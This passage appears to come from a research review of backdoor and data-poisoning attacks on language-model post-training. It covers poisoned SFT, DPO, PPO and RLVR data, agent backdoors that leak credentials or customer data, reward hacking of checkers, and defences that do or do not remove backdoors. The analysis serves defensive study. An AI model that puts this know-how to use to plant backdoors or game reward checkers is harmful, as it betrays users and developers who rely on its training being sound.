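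Poisoning the DPO data alone also worked better here than in earlier experiments. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison about 4–5% of pairs when choosing them at random, and the DPO models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reached only 30% and 7% with a tenth of the pairs poisoned. The target behaviour may explain part of the difference. A model that has just learned to follow 20,000 ordinary instructions only has to stop refusing harmful ones, whereas the BenchDoor models had to produce a particular, unrequested opinion. The measure was also lenient, since it counted a bare offer to help with a harmful request as a success.

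### SFT followed by PPO

With PPO, poisoning only the SFT data or only the reward model's preference pairs did not work. Clean PPO reduced the SFT backdoor to near zero in all four models. After clean SFT, PPO using a reward model trained with 5% of its pairs poisoned (roughly 2,100) did not produce a meaningful attack success rate. When both stages were poisoned, the attack succeeded on the larger models but failed completely on Qwen3 1.7B. On Llama 3, with the same 5% of pairs poisoned, as few as 22 poisoned SFT examples made triggered responses clearly more harmful after PPO.

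Sanderson and colleagues label their chart of attack success rates for each combination of SFT and reward-model poison as Qwen3 1.7B, but it probably shows a larger model. They write that Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack, and they show elsewhere that it did so even with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The larger model is perhaps Llama 3, for which the appendix has a matching chart of reward scores. The main finding does not depend on the label, because the Llama 3 scores also show that triggered responses became more harmful only when both stages contained poison.

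The two kinds of poison complement each other because PPO can reinforce only the responses the model samples, and SFT poison makes harmful ones more frequent. With 2,000 triggered prompts and one response to each, raising the model's compliance rate from 0.1% to 5% increases the number of harmful responses available for the poisoned reward model to reward from about 2 to 100.

The difference in training time is similarly large. Suppose that training moves the log-odds $s$ of the harmful answer at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$ from the earlier example with two possible answers, where $\Delta$ is the reward model's preference for the harmful one, and that nothing pushes back. The time needed to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half is then

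$$t = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{s_0}^{0}\frac{ds}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\Delta}\big(e^{-s_0}-e^{s_0}-2s_0\big), \qquad s_0=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

This is about $1013/\Delta$ for a starting probability of 0.1% and $25/\Delta$ for 5%, a ratio of about 40.

SFT poison also makes the KL penalty less protective, because the penalty then keeps the policy close to a model that already complies. At the solution of the PPO objective, the log-odds of the harmful answer are those of the reference model plus $\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the harmful answer's reward minus the refusal's and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With the $\beta = 0.3$ that Sanderson and colleagues used, the reward model would have to score the harmful answer 2.1 points higher to make both answers equally likely if the SFT model gave the harmful one 0.1% of the time, but only 0.9 points higher if the SFT model gave it 5% of the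 time.

In the experiment, the models trained on 90 poisoned SFT examples already complied with most triggered requests before PPO began, so the poisoned reward model mainly had to preserve an existing backdoor. This is much easier than installing one by poisoning only the preference data.

Qwen3 1.7B reached 100% after SFT and DPO, so it was large enough to hold this backdoor. Something about PPO must have made it resistant, though Sanderson and colleagues attribute the resistance to the model's limited capacity. One small model is also too little evidence for a general size threshold. Rando and Tramèr found no effect of model size on the amount of poison needed between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

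### Why Rando and Tramèr's attack worked

In their main runs, Rando and Tramèr poisoned both the SFT data and the preference data, which could explain why their attack worked when poisoning the reward model alone failed for Sanderson and colleagues. In both papers, poisoning the SFT data but not the reward model did not leave a working backdoor at the end of the pipeline.

Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF made the backdoor generalise. The later results suggest instead that SFT made harmful answers to triggered prompts slightly more likely, and PPO then amplified them. The increase after SFT would have been too small to appear in the test, which used only the most likely response to each prompt. This is an inference, because neither team measured how often the SFT models in Rando and Tramèr's experiment gave harmful answers when sampled many times.

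Rando and Tramèr's footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data conflicts with the newer result from Sanderson and colleagues, although both could be true. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data contained more than 4,000 explicit refusals. Rando and Tramèr used the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset, and their models were still much less harmless after SFT than after clean PPO. Even with clean data, such a model might give enough harmful answers for a poisoned reward model to reinforce. If so, thorough refusal training during SFT would protect against reward-model poison as well as ordinary misuse, but nobody has tested this directly.

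### Two attackers with different triggers

Sanderson and colleagues describe the danger as coming from several attackers who poison different stages. But all the strong results above use the same trigger in both stages, so they apply to one attacker with access to both datasets, or to several who have agreed on a trigger.

The paper also tests Llama 3 with a different trigger in each stage. The SFT trigger was in 1% of the refusal examples, and in the DPO version a second trigger was in 1% of the preference pairs. A clean reward model gave the responses an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Scores with both triggers in the prompt were similar to those with the DPO trigger alone. In the PPO version, with 3% of the pairs poisoned, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the preference-data trigger had almost none.

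Attackers who act independently therefore seem to gain little from each other. This supports the proposal by Baumgärtner and colleagues to take SFT data and preference data from different sources, since an attacker who cannot reach both loses the advantage of combining them. Separation protects less with DPO than with PPO, because an attacker who poisons enough DPO pairs does not need to poison the SFT data too.

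### SFT, DPO and PPO in sequence

Sanderson and colleagues also ran all three stages on Llama 3 and Qwen3 8B, poisoning 5% of the reward model's pairs each time. They report these results as reward scores, not attack success rates.

When the DPO data was clean, poison in the SFT data and the reward model had little effect, because DPO suppressed the SFT backdoor before PPO began and the poisoned reward model did not restore it. When the DPO data contained poison, triggered responses were still clearly more harmful at the end of PPO, whether or not the SFT data was also poisoned.

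A developer could read this as a reason to put a clean DPO stage between SFT and PPO. The results are weaker evidence on whether a DPO backdoor can survive clean reinforcement learning, because in every three-stage run the reward model favoured harmful responses to triggered prompts, so PPO reinforced the backdoor. A run with poisoned DPO followed by clean PPO would test this.

The experiments do not include GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Sanderson and colleagues consider it safe from preference poisoning because it can use rules instead of preference labels. However, *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes experiments that planted backdoors through the training data for such rule-based rewards.

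### Suppressed or removed

An attack success rate near zero after clean training can mean that the training removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. If part of the backdoor remains in the weights, an attacker needs less new poison to restore it during later training, and even harmless fine-tuning might bring it back.

The example with two possible answers shows how a backdoor could be intact but invisible. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 0.1% of the time without the trigger and 95% of the time with it. The trigger then multiplies the odds of compliance by about 19,000. Now suppose clean preference training makes the model more cautious about all harmful requests and lowers the log-odds of compliance by 8, with and without the trigger:

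| State of the model | Compliance without the trigger | Compliance with the trigger | Effect of the trigger on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 0.1% | 95% | about 19,000-fold |
| Backdoor suppressed | 0.00003% | 0.6% | about 19,000-fold |
| Backdoor removed | 0.00003% | 0.00003% | none |

The values in the table are hypothetical. In a test on 250 triggered prompts, the model with the suppressed backdoor would be expected to give one or two harmful responses and the other model none, so the test would barely distinguish them. But to make each model comply half of the time, training would have to raise the log-odds of compliance by only about 5 for the first model, compared with about 15 for the second.

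Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates SFT backdoors without eliminating them, because the attack success rate rises sharply when the preference data contains poison. But in these two-stage runs, clean and poisoned preference training each start from the same SFT model, so no model loses its backdoor in clean training and then regains it. The results show that a backdoored model is easier to poison again, and that poison in the preference data can stop the backdoor from fading. They do not show how much of the backdoor remains after clean training.

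The three-stage runs come closer to testing this, because clean DPO comes before the poisoned reward model. The backdoor stayed suppressed in those runs. DPO might have removed it, or triggered compliance might have become so rare that PPO had almost nothing to reward, as in the second row of the table. PPO's failure to restore a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that none remains.

A more sensitive test would count how many new poisoned examples it takes to restore the backdoor after clean DPO, and compare that with the number needed to plant it in a model that never had it. Other experiments give reason to expect a difference. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor that had seemed to be gone returned during harmless training, and Huang and colleagues found traces of an old trigger in the activations of a model that no longer responded to it. Until someone runs this test for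 preference training, it is safer to assume that clean DPO suppresses an SFT backdoor rather than removes it.

### Two tests of preference training as a cure

One epoch of a kind of training that developers do anyway suppressed the backdoor, reducing its attack success rate to zero. But in two other papers, clean preference training had much less effect on backdoors planted through SFT.

In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned the written-out reasoning in datasets that teach models to reason step by step, but left the questions and final answers correct. The resulting models recommended a particular product or repeated a false idea when a user asked about a certain topic, and behaved normally on other topics. The topic acted as the trigger, although none of the poisoned examples was a question about it.

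They tested DPO on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems:

| State of the model | Attack success rate | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Mathematics problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| After one epoch of clean DPO | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| After two epochs of clean DPO | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

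With 100 test questions, a fall from 60% to 56% is a difference of four questions and could easily be chance. The fall after two epochs is larger, but the model lost even more of its ability in mathematics, the subject it was being trained on. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that the reasoning in the DPO data conflicted with what the model had learned before, so it unlearned the useful and harmful parts together. They conclude that a defender would need preference data designed for the purpose.

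Further SFT weakened the backdoor even less. The attack success rate on a 14-billion-parameter model went from 81% to 80% after three epochs of training on clean reasoning examples. However, the clean dataset was only as large as the poisoned one, whereas Souly and colleagues had used up to 100,000 clean examples to remove their backdoors from Llama.

*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) studies chat models for psychological counselling. The trigger is an expression of distress that an ordinary user might write, so the backdoor can do harm without the attacker being present. The trigger makes the model steer the conversation towards treatment with medication.

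They trained three versions of this backdoor into Llama 3 8B, each with 500 poisoned dialogues added to 4,759 clean ones. For the simplest version, they report a poisoning rate of 0.58%, counting only the one poisoned reply in each dialogue and dividing by all the exchanges in the clean dataset. The poisoned dialogues make up 9.5% of all the dialogues.

The defences were DPO and PPO, both based on 10,000 general safety preferences:

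| Behaviour after the trigger | No defence | After clean DPO | After clean PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific antidepressant in the next reply | 84.3% | 85.1% | 50.7% |
| Leads up to a named drug over three replies | 66.4% | 66.4% | 49.3% |
| Steers towards professional treatment over fifteen replies | 87.1% | 83.0% | 77.0% |

DPO had practically no effect on the first two behaviours. The increase in the first row amounts to one test dialogue out of 134. PPO reduced both, but the backdoor still worked about half the time. For the first behaviour, screening the replies with the safety classifier Llama Guard was almost as effective as PPO, with an attack success rate of 56.7%.

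The third row is harder to interpret because recommending counselling or a medical assessment also counted as success. A clean model did this in 59.65% of its replies when given the same conversations as the backdoored model. Much of the 77% after PPO may therefore be ordinary behaviour for a counselling model. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the backdoored model had already steered those conversations.

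Xia and colleagues point out that this defence was not well matched. The safety preferences were in English and covered general dangers, while the counselling dialogues were in Chinese. The test also covered only one base model and one dataset. They measured the attack success rate after these defences but not the quality of the counselling, so PPO may have reduced the steering partly by making the model worse at counselling. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, both PPO and DPO brought the attack success rate to near zero, so the table is not enough to conclude that PPO removes backdoors better than DPO.

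### Why Sleeper Agents gave a different result

In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors in the largest models survived reinforcement learning against a clean preference model. But Sanderson and colleagues found that clean PPO reduced the effect of their backdoors to near zero. The clean training contained no triggers in either case, so exposure to triggers during that training cannot explain the difference.

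The amount of poison could explain the difference here too. Hubinger's team controlled the whole fine-tuning run, whereas Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 poisoned SFT examples.

A small dose doesn't by itself explain suppression, however. Chaudhari and colleagues usually poisoned ten of 1,000 examples (1%) and found that the behaviour largely survived DPO. Model size doesn't explain suppression either. Chaudhari and colleagues' DPO experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters, and Xia and colleagues' model was the same size as Sanderson and colleagues' largest. Hubinger's finding that small models lose backdoors more easily may hold within one experiment, but it doesn't account for the differences between these results.

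The content of the clean training fits these results better. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and their clean preference pairs taught models how to respond to such requests, so every clean pair was relevant to the planted behaviour. Chaudhari and colleagues tried to remove product recommendations and false ideas with mathematics problems, and Xia and colleagues tried to remove medication advice in Chinese with general safety data in English. Neither dataset contained much that would train the model to change the planted behaviour.

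*Sleeper Agents* does not fit this explanation easily, because its preference model did penalise both planted behaviours. But the models hardly ever showed those behaviours without the trigger, so the penalty was almost never applied. Sanderson and colleagues' models also behaved well without the trigger, but they still had to learn a new way of responding to harmful requests. Anthropic's preferred responses are often short and conversational, unlike the formal refusals in the SFT data. This change in style resembles the pirate training in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, which suppressed backdoors by changing how the model spoke on every prompt.

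This explanation is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, including the models, the learning rates and how the backdoor was planted. For example, Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned the model's reasoning, and in the largest models in *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors trained with reasoning were the most persistent. Varying the number of poisoned examples and the topic of the clean preference data separately, with everything else fixed, could show which matters more.

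If content matters most, standard safety data is a sensible choice against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but a poor one against a backdoor that makes it recommend a product or change its advice to a patient.

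## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards: does it remove backdoors or admit them?

Many developers now finish post-training with reinforcement learning in which a rule or test scores the answers. In three experiments so far, this stage left backdoors that the model had acquired earlier about as active as before, although training that comes last might be expected to remove them. In a fourth, 200 poisoned prompts were enough to plant a new backdoor, even though this stage uses no human preferences that an attacker could falsify.

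### How GRPO learns from a checker

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. PPO trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this model. The language model answers each prompt several times, and GRPO compares the answers with one another. If the $G$ answers to a prompt earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

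$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight answers pass the test and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

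With checkable rewards, the training data consists of prompts and whatever the checker needs, such as correct answers or tests for a program, so it has no preference labels for an attacker to swap. This protection comes from the reward, not from GRPO, which also works with a reward model. A developer who mixes in a preference reward model, as DeepSeek did in R1's final stage, reintroduces preference labels.

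### Coding agents that inherit a backdoor

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a scenario in which a developer unknowingly downloads a backdoored model and turns it into a software-engineering agent. When the agent reads code containing the trigger, it issues a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker.

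The developer first ran SFT on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks, then ran 150 steps of GRPO on 1,600 tasks, with four attempts at each. An attempt earned full reward for fixing the problem and partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one. The trigger appeared in neither stage. Zhan and colleagues tested each model on 100 triggered inputs, once with the trigger at a random point in the agent's work and once with it as early as possible.

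| Model | Trigger position | ASR after clean SFT | ASR after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | random | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | random | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | random | 7% | 8% |
| 3B | early | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | early | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | early | 6% | 12% |

All three models started with a 100% attack success rate in the random-position test. SFT removed most of the backdoor, and GRPO then changed the result by at most one input in 100.

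The increase from 6% to 12% amounts to six inputs and could be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the 7B model's ASR rose during GRPO from 51% to 70% with an early trigger, but only from 41% to 44% with a random one. The data for planting, testing and clean training partly overlapped in that version. Zhan and colleagues do not know what caused these increases or whether they would recur.

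Even the low rates are a problem for an agent that may read the trigger many times. If encounters were independent, an attack success rate of 8% would give the attacker an 81% chance of at least one success in 20 encounters.

Another 3,100 SFT updates on the same data lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues then trained the model for a further 3,100 updates on records it had not seen before, which lowered the ASR to 2%. The new records were of failed attempts at programming tasks, so it is unclear whether their novelty or their different content caused the larger drop. Zhan and colleagues did not establish that the model could still program well afterwards.

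Much of the contrast between SFT and GRPO may come from how hard each stage trained the model. SFT used a learning rate 100 times as high and 20 times as many updates. With the optimiser in this experiment, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move, so SFT could move the weights about 2,000 times as far. Low learning rates are normal in reinforcement learning, so the result is still useful to developers, but it does not show that GRPO would leave a backdoor in place at every training strength.

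The 30B model is also a poor example of a stealthy attack. It solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the backdoor was planted and 20 afterwards. A developer who compared the two versions would notice the drop. Zhan and colleagues, who planted the backdoor, also found that an attacker can make a backdoor considerably more persistent by training the model further before releasing it.

### A better agent with the same backdoor

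Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Malice in Agentland*, and weak training cannot explain it. They planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent by poisoning 5% of its SFT data, or 200 examples. The trigger made the agent leak the customer's personal information through one of its tools. They then ran GRPO on 200 clean tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

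| Stage | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one epoch of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two epochs | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three epochs | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The training changed the model enough to make the agent clearly better at its job, but the backdoor remained intact. A developer who tracked only task completion would have seen the improvement and missed the backdoor.

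Boisvert and colleagues point out that the reward depended only on the task's outcome. An agent can leak a customer's data and still complete the task, so the reward would not have discouraged the leak even if the trigger had appeared during training. In another of their experiments, however, the trigger sent a web-browsing agent to the attacker's site, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A reward for task completion would penalise that behaviour if the trigger appeared in the training tasks.

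Clean SFT also weakened Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors less than Zhan and colleagues'. After training on thousands of clean examples, Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents still had an ASR above 90%, and their web-browsing agents had an ASR of 100%. The amount of poison probably doesn't explain the difference, at least for the customer-service agents, because about half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger in both studies. The way of measuring success may matter more, since Zhan and colleagues checked only the agent's next action, whereas Boisvert and colleagues counted a leak at any point in the task. An agent with a 20% chance of misbehaving at each of ten steps would misbehave at least once in 89% of tasks.

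### A backdoor that survives from pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through every stage of training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and then turned the models into command-line agents with clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. The trigger, either a rare string of characters or a kind of file path that can occur in ordinary use, made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

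| Trigger, 4B model | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command in any of 32 attempts. A score of 92.7% is possible even if only about 8% of individual attempts succeed, so a large fall in the success rate per attempt might barely change the score. By this measure, neither DPO nor GRPO weakened either backdoor much. Backdoors were also stronger in larger models. After GRPO, the file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts for the 0.6B model and 51.9% for the 1.7B model.

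Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, but those experiments used only 250 poisoned documents, compared with about 500,000 here. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare string, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts after GRPO, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

### Why this training puts little pressure on a backdoor

As with other clean training, the likely reason is that if no prompt contains the trigger, the reward never depends on how the model responds to it. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

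Clean preference training suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' backdoors, perhaps because its pairs dealt with harmful requests, which the backdoors also affected. Fixing bugs or changing a customer's order has no such connection with stealing credentials. GRPO also trains the model on its own answers, so it may change existing behaviour less than SFT on text from another source. PPO safety training in *Sleeper Agents* penalised the planted behaviours but failed to remove the backdoors, which suggests that the trigger's absence from training matters even when the reward is well chosen.

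Reinforcement learning can help more against a backdoor when the reward concerns the backdoor itself. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) used GRPO to reward a poisoned model for proposing triggers that reproduced its planted behaviour. Across five types of backdoor, the model's score for stating the real trigger rose to between 0.54 and 1.00, compared with at most 0.008 after SFT alone. Unlike an ordinary reward for solving tasks, this reward requires a way to recognise the bad behaviour.

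### Planting a backdoor with prompts alone

*Backdoors in RLVR* describes an attack that adds prompts to the reinforcement learning dataset. The attacker writes no responses, and the checker still works as intended, with correct reference answers. Each poisoned prompt ties a question that the checker can score to a harmful request. The checker tests only the answer to the question, but the model tends to earn the reward when it complies with the request and lose it when it refuses.

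As with a poisoned reward model, the attack needs a model that sometimes misbehaves. Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ responses to a poisoned prompt comply and earn the reward, while the others refuse and earn nothing. In the example with two possible answers, GRPO then pushes the log-odds of compliance upwards at the rate

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The attack used eight responses per prompt. The push is zero if none of them complies, 0.33 if one does, and at most 0.5, when four do. A single compliant response therefore gives two-thirds of the maximum push. A model that complies 5% of the time produces at least one compliant response in about a third of groups of eight, but one that complies 0.1% of the time does so in fewer than one group in 100. In the experiment, repeated sampling did produce harmful answers from the safety-trained models.

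The attack used 200 poisoned prompts alongside 8,000 to 13,000 clean ones in mathematics, science or programming, which gives a poisoning rate of 1.5% to 2.4% of the prompts for reinforcement learning. The results for mathematics were as follows:

| Model | ASR of the original model | ASR after clean training | ASR after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
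| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Science and programming gave similar results. The abstract gives the average loss of safety as 73%, but in the full table the average ASR rises by 55 percentage points, from 14% in the original models to 69%. The poisoned models were about as accurate on ordinary tasks as models trained on clean prompts, and about as safe when the trigger was absent. For a fixed number of poisoned prompts, the amount of clean data made little difference to the ASR, as Souly and colleagues had found for SFT.

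These rates count a harmful request as successful if any of eight responses is harmful, so a user who gets only one response would see the behaviour less often. The rates for the original models also seem to come from prompts without the trigger. On three standard tests of harmful requests, the original 7B Qwen model had an average attack success rate of 14% without the trigger and 23% with it, while the poisoned model had a rate of 65% with the trigger. The trigger is a long set of instructions that somewhat weakens the model's safety training by itself, so the poisoned training accounts for about 42 points of the 51-point gap between 14% and 65%.

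The attack also worked on a small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. After the model was trained on mathematics, the attack success rate was 84.2%. Responses with the longest reasoning were slightly more likely to be harmful than those with the shortest.

*Backdoors in RLVR* also compares planting backdoors through SFT, RLHF and checkable rewards. SFT was the easiest route, since about 50 poisoned examples had as much effect as the attack on checkable rewards. RLHF was the hardest, even with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned. This agrees with the earlier evidence that it is hard to corrupt a chat model by corrupting its reward model.

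### Four defences on SFT and RLVR backdoors

The most useful part of the paper for a defender is a test of four defences on backdoors from both routes. Two of them, CleanGen and CROW, are the ones that Das and colleagues tested. The other two add text to the model's input:

- Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) adds a suffix of 20 learned tokens to the system prompt to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.
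- Self-Reminder adds a plain sentence to the user's prompt telling the model to refuse them.

The table shows the attack success rates for Qwen2.5 3B. Each poisoned dataset contained 200 examples.

| Defence | SFT backdoor | RLVR backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Self-Reminder | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| CleanGen | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| CROW | 23.5% | 61.0% |

RPO and Self-Reminder did little against either backdoor. CleanGen and CROW cut the SFT backdoor's ASR by about two-thirds but hardly affected the RLVR backdoor. On average, the four defences lowered the RLVR backdoor's ASR by only about 10 points.

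The paper attributes the difference to the training method. On this account, SFT creates a shallow association that defences can find and remove, while reinforcement learning changes how the model decides what to do. But the triggers also differed, with a single unusual word for the SFT backdoor and the long set of instructions for the RLVR backdoor, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the trigger.

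The length and wording of the trigger may well explain the results. CROW simulates a trigger by slightly disturbing the model's input, and these disturbances may resemble one odd word more than a page of instructions. CleanGen relies on a reference model that behaves normally, but these instructions made even the original Qwen model more likely to comply. A reference model given the same prompt might therefore assign fairly high probabilities to the harmful words, so that CleanGen leaves many of them in place.

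Das and colleagues had also found that CROW can work against one SFT backdoor and fail against another. A fairer test would be to plant the same long trigger by SFT and by RLVR, then apply the four defences to both. For now, it is safest not to assume that a defence that works against a short-trigger SFT backdoor will also work against the long-trigger RLVR backdoor.

None of the four defences screens the training prompts, though these may be the attack's weakest point. According to the paper, the attack's long trigger is easier to detect than a short one. Developers also have no obvious reason to include harmful requests in a dataset of mathematics problems, whereas they deliberately include them in preference data. A simple search for such requests might therefore catch many poisoned prompts, although it would be less useful for a dataset that mixes mathematics with safety training data.

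### What a checkable reward does and does not protect

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) claims that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", because a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used rule-based rewards instead of neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found the neural models open to reward hacking in large-scale training.

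With checkable rewards, an attacker can't plant a backdoor by falsifying preference labels, because there are none. But a rule checks only the part of the response it was written for, and *Backdoors in RLVR* exploits this through the prompts, even though the checker makes no errors.

Checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors and traces them to wrong reference answers, faulty extraction of the model's answer, weaknesses in the checker itself, and access that lets the model alter the checker. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

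How much harm an error does depends on whether the model can learn to exploit it. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct answer still earns 0.7 more reward on average than a wrong one, compared with 1 under a perfect checker. Such errors mostly slow training down. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage. In another experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word, and the model's accuracy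 fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. Errors learned this way are not backdoors, because they affect the model's behaviour on all prompts. However, an attacker who could make the checker err only on triggered prompts could plant a backdoor more directly than by poisoning prompts. Developers therefore need to protect the tests and reference answers as well as the prompts.

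Training is also vulnerable when a developer spreads the work over other people's computers. GRPO suits this arrangement because the computers need to exchange only text. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied dishonest participants who submit correct answers with unwanted material in the reasoning. The checker gives the whole response full reward, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every word in it, so the honest participants' models learn the unwanted material too.

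When a quarter of the participants were dishonest, the honest models inserted an attacker's chosen phrase in almost all their responses after about 40 training steps. In a programming task, more than half of their responses included the attacker's software library. Most of these behaviours have no trigger, but the method lets an attacker write the responses, which ordinary GRPO does not.

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a participant rejects a response if any word falls outside the 50 that their own model ranks as most likely at that point. This works only if all participants train the same model. It stopped the inserted phrase and the library but not the false sum 2 + 2 = 5, because the models already ranked the wrong digit high enough to pass.

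The second defence uses another language model to judge each response and withholds the reward from suspicious ones. It also stopped the attacks involving the phrase and the library, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum. However, in a separate test the judge accepted only about 75% of good, honest solutions. Neither defence stopped an attack that made responses needlessly long, because every step in those responses was correct and came from the model itself.

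## Screening preference data and training robustly on it

A poisoned SFT example has to contain the response the attacker wants. A developer can therefore search the data for the unwanted behaviour, such as harmful instructions where there should be a refusal. A developer can also discard the examples that a briefly trained model predicts worst, as Wan and colleagues did. Neither check catches every poisoned example, because an attacker can use correctly labelled examples or hide the poison in the reasoning.

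Poison is harder to filter out of preference data than out of ordinary fine-tuning data. Preference data normally contains harmful prompts and responses, and the poison can be a single swapped label that looks like an honest difference of opinion.

Suppose a developer has a trustworthy reward model from another source and discards every pair on which it disagrees with the label. The model agrees with honest annotators on 73% of pairs, like Rando and Tramèr's clean 7B model. If an attacker has swapped 5% of 42,500 pairs, this filter removes about 1,550 of the 2,125 swapped pairs and about 10,900 honest ones, so only about one discarded pair in eight is poisoned.

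The filter would still lower the poisoning rate from 5% to 1.9%, which is below the level at which Rando and Tramèr's attack worked. But it would remove 29% of the data, and the new model could learn little from the remaining pairs that the old reward model had not already learned.

Looking at many pairs together should work better, at least when the trigger is a fixed word or phrase. If 212 clean prompts share a phrase, the trusted reward model's rankings should differ from about 57 of their labels, give or take 6 or 7. If an attacker has swapped all 212 labels, the rankings should differ from about 155. A developer could run this comparison for every phrase that recurs in the prompts, but it would be much harder to apply to a trigger such as a writing style. These figures are calculated, and the defence has not been tested.

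### How a swapped label changes DPO training

Another approach is to limit the damage poisoned data can do without identifying it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes such a method for DPO, called Trim-K. Trim-K starts from a simple property of the DPO loss, taken from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

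For one preference pair, let $z$ be the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$. Swapping the label turns $z$ into $-z$, so the loss changes by

$$-\log\sigma(-z)+\log\sigma(z) = \log\frac{\sigma(z)}{\sigma(-z)} = \log e^{z} = z.$$

The reference model does not change during training, so its terms drop out of the gradient. A swap therefore changes the gradient of the loss by

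$$\nabla_\theta z = \beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big).$$

In a language model, this vector changes as the weights change. Yang and colleagues mainly analyse a much simpler kind of model, called log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\psi(x,y')^\top\theta\big)}.$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Both responses have the same denominator, so it cancels, and the change in the gradient becomes

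$$\beta\,v, \qquad v=\psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-).$$

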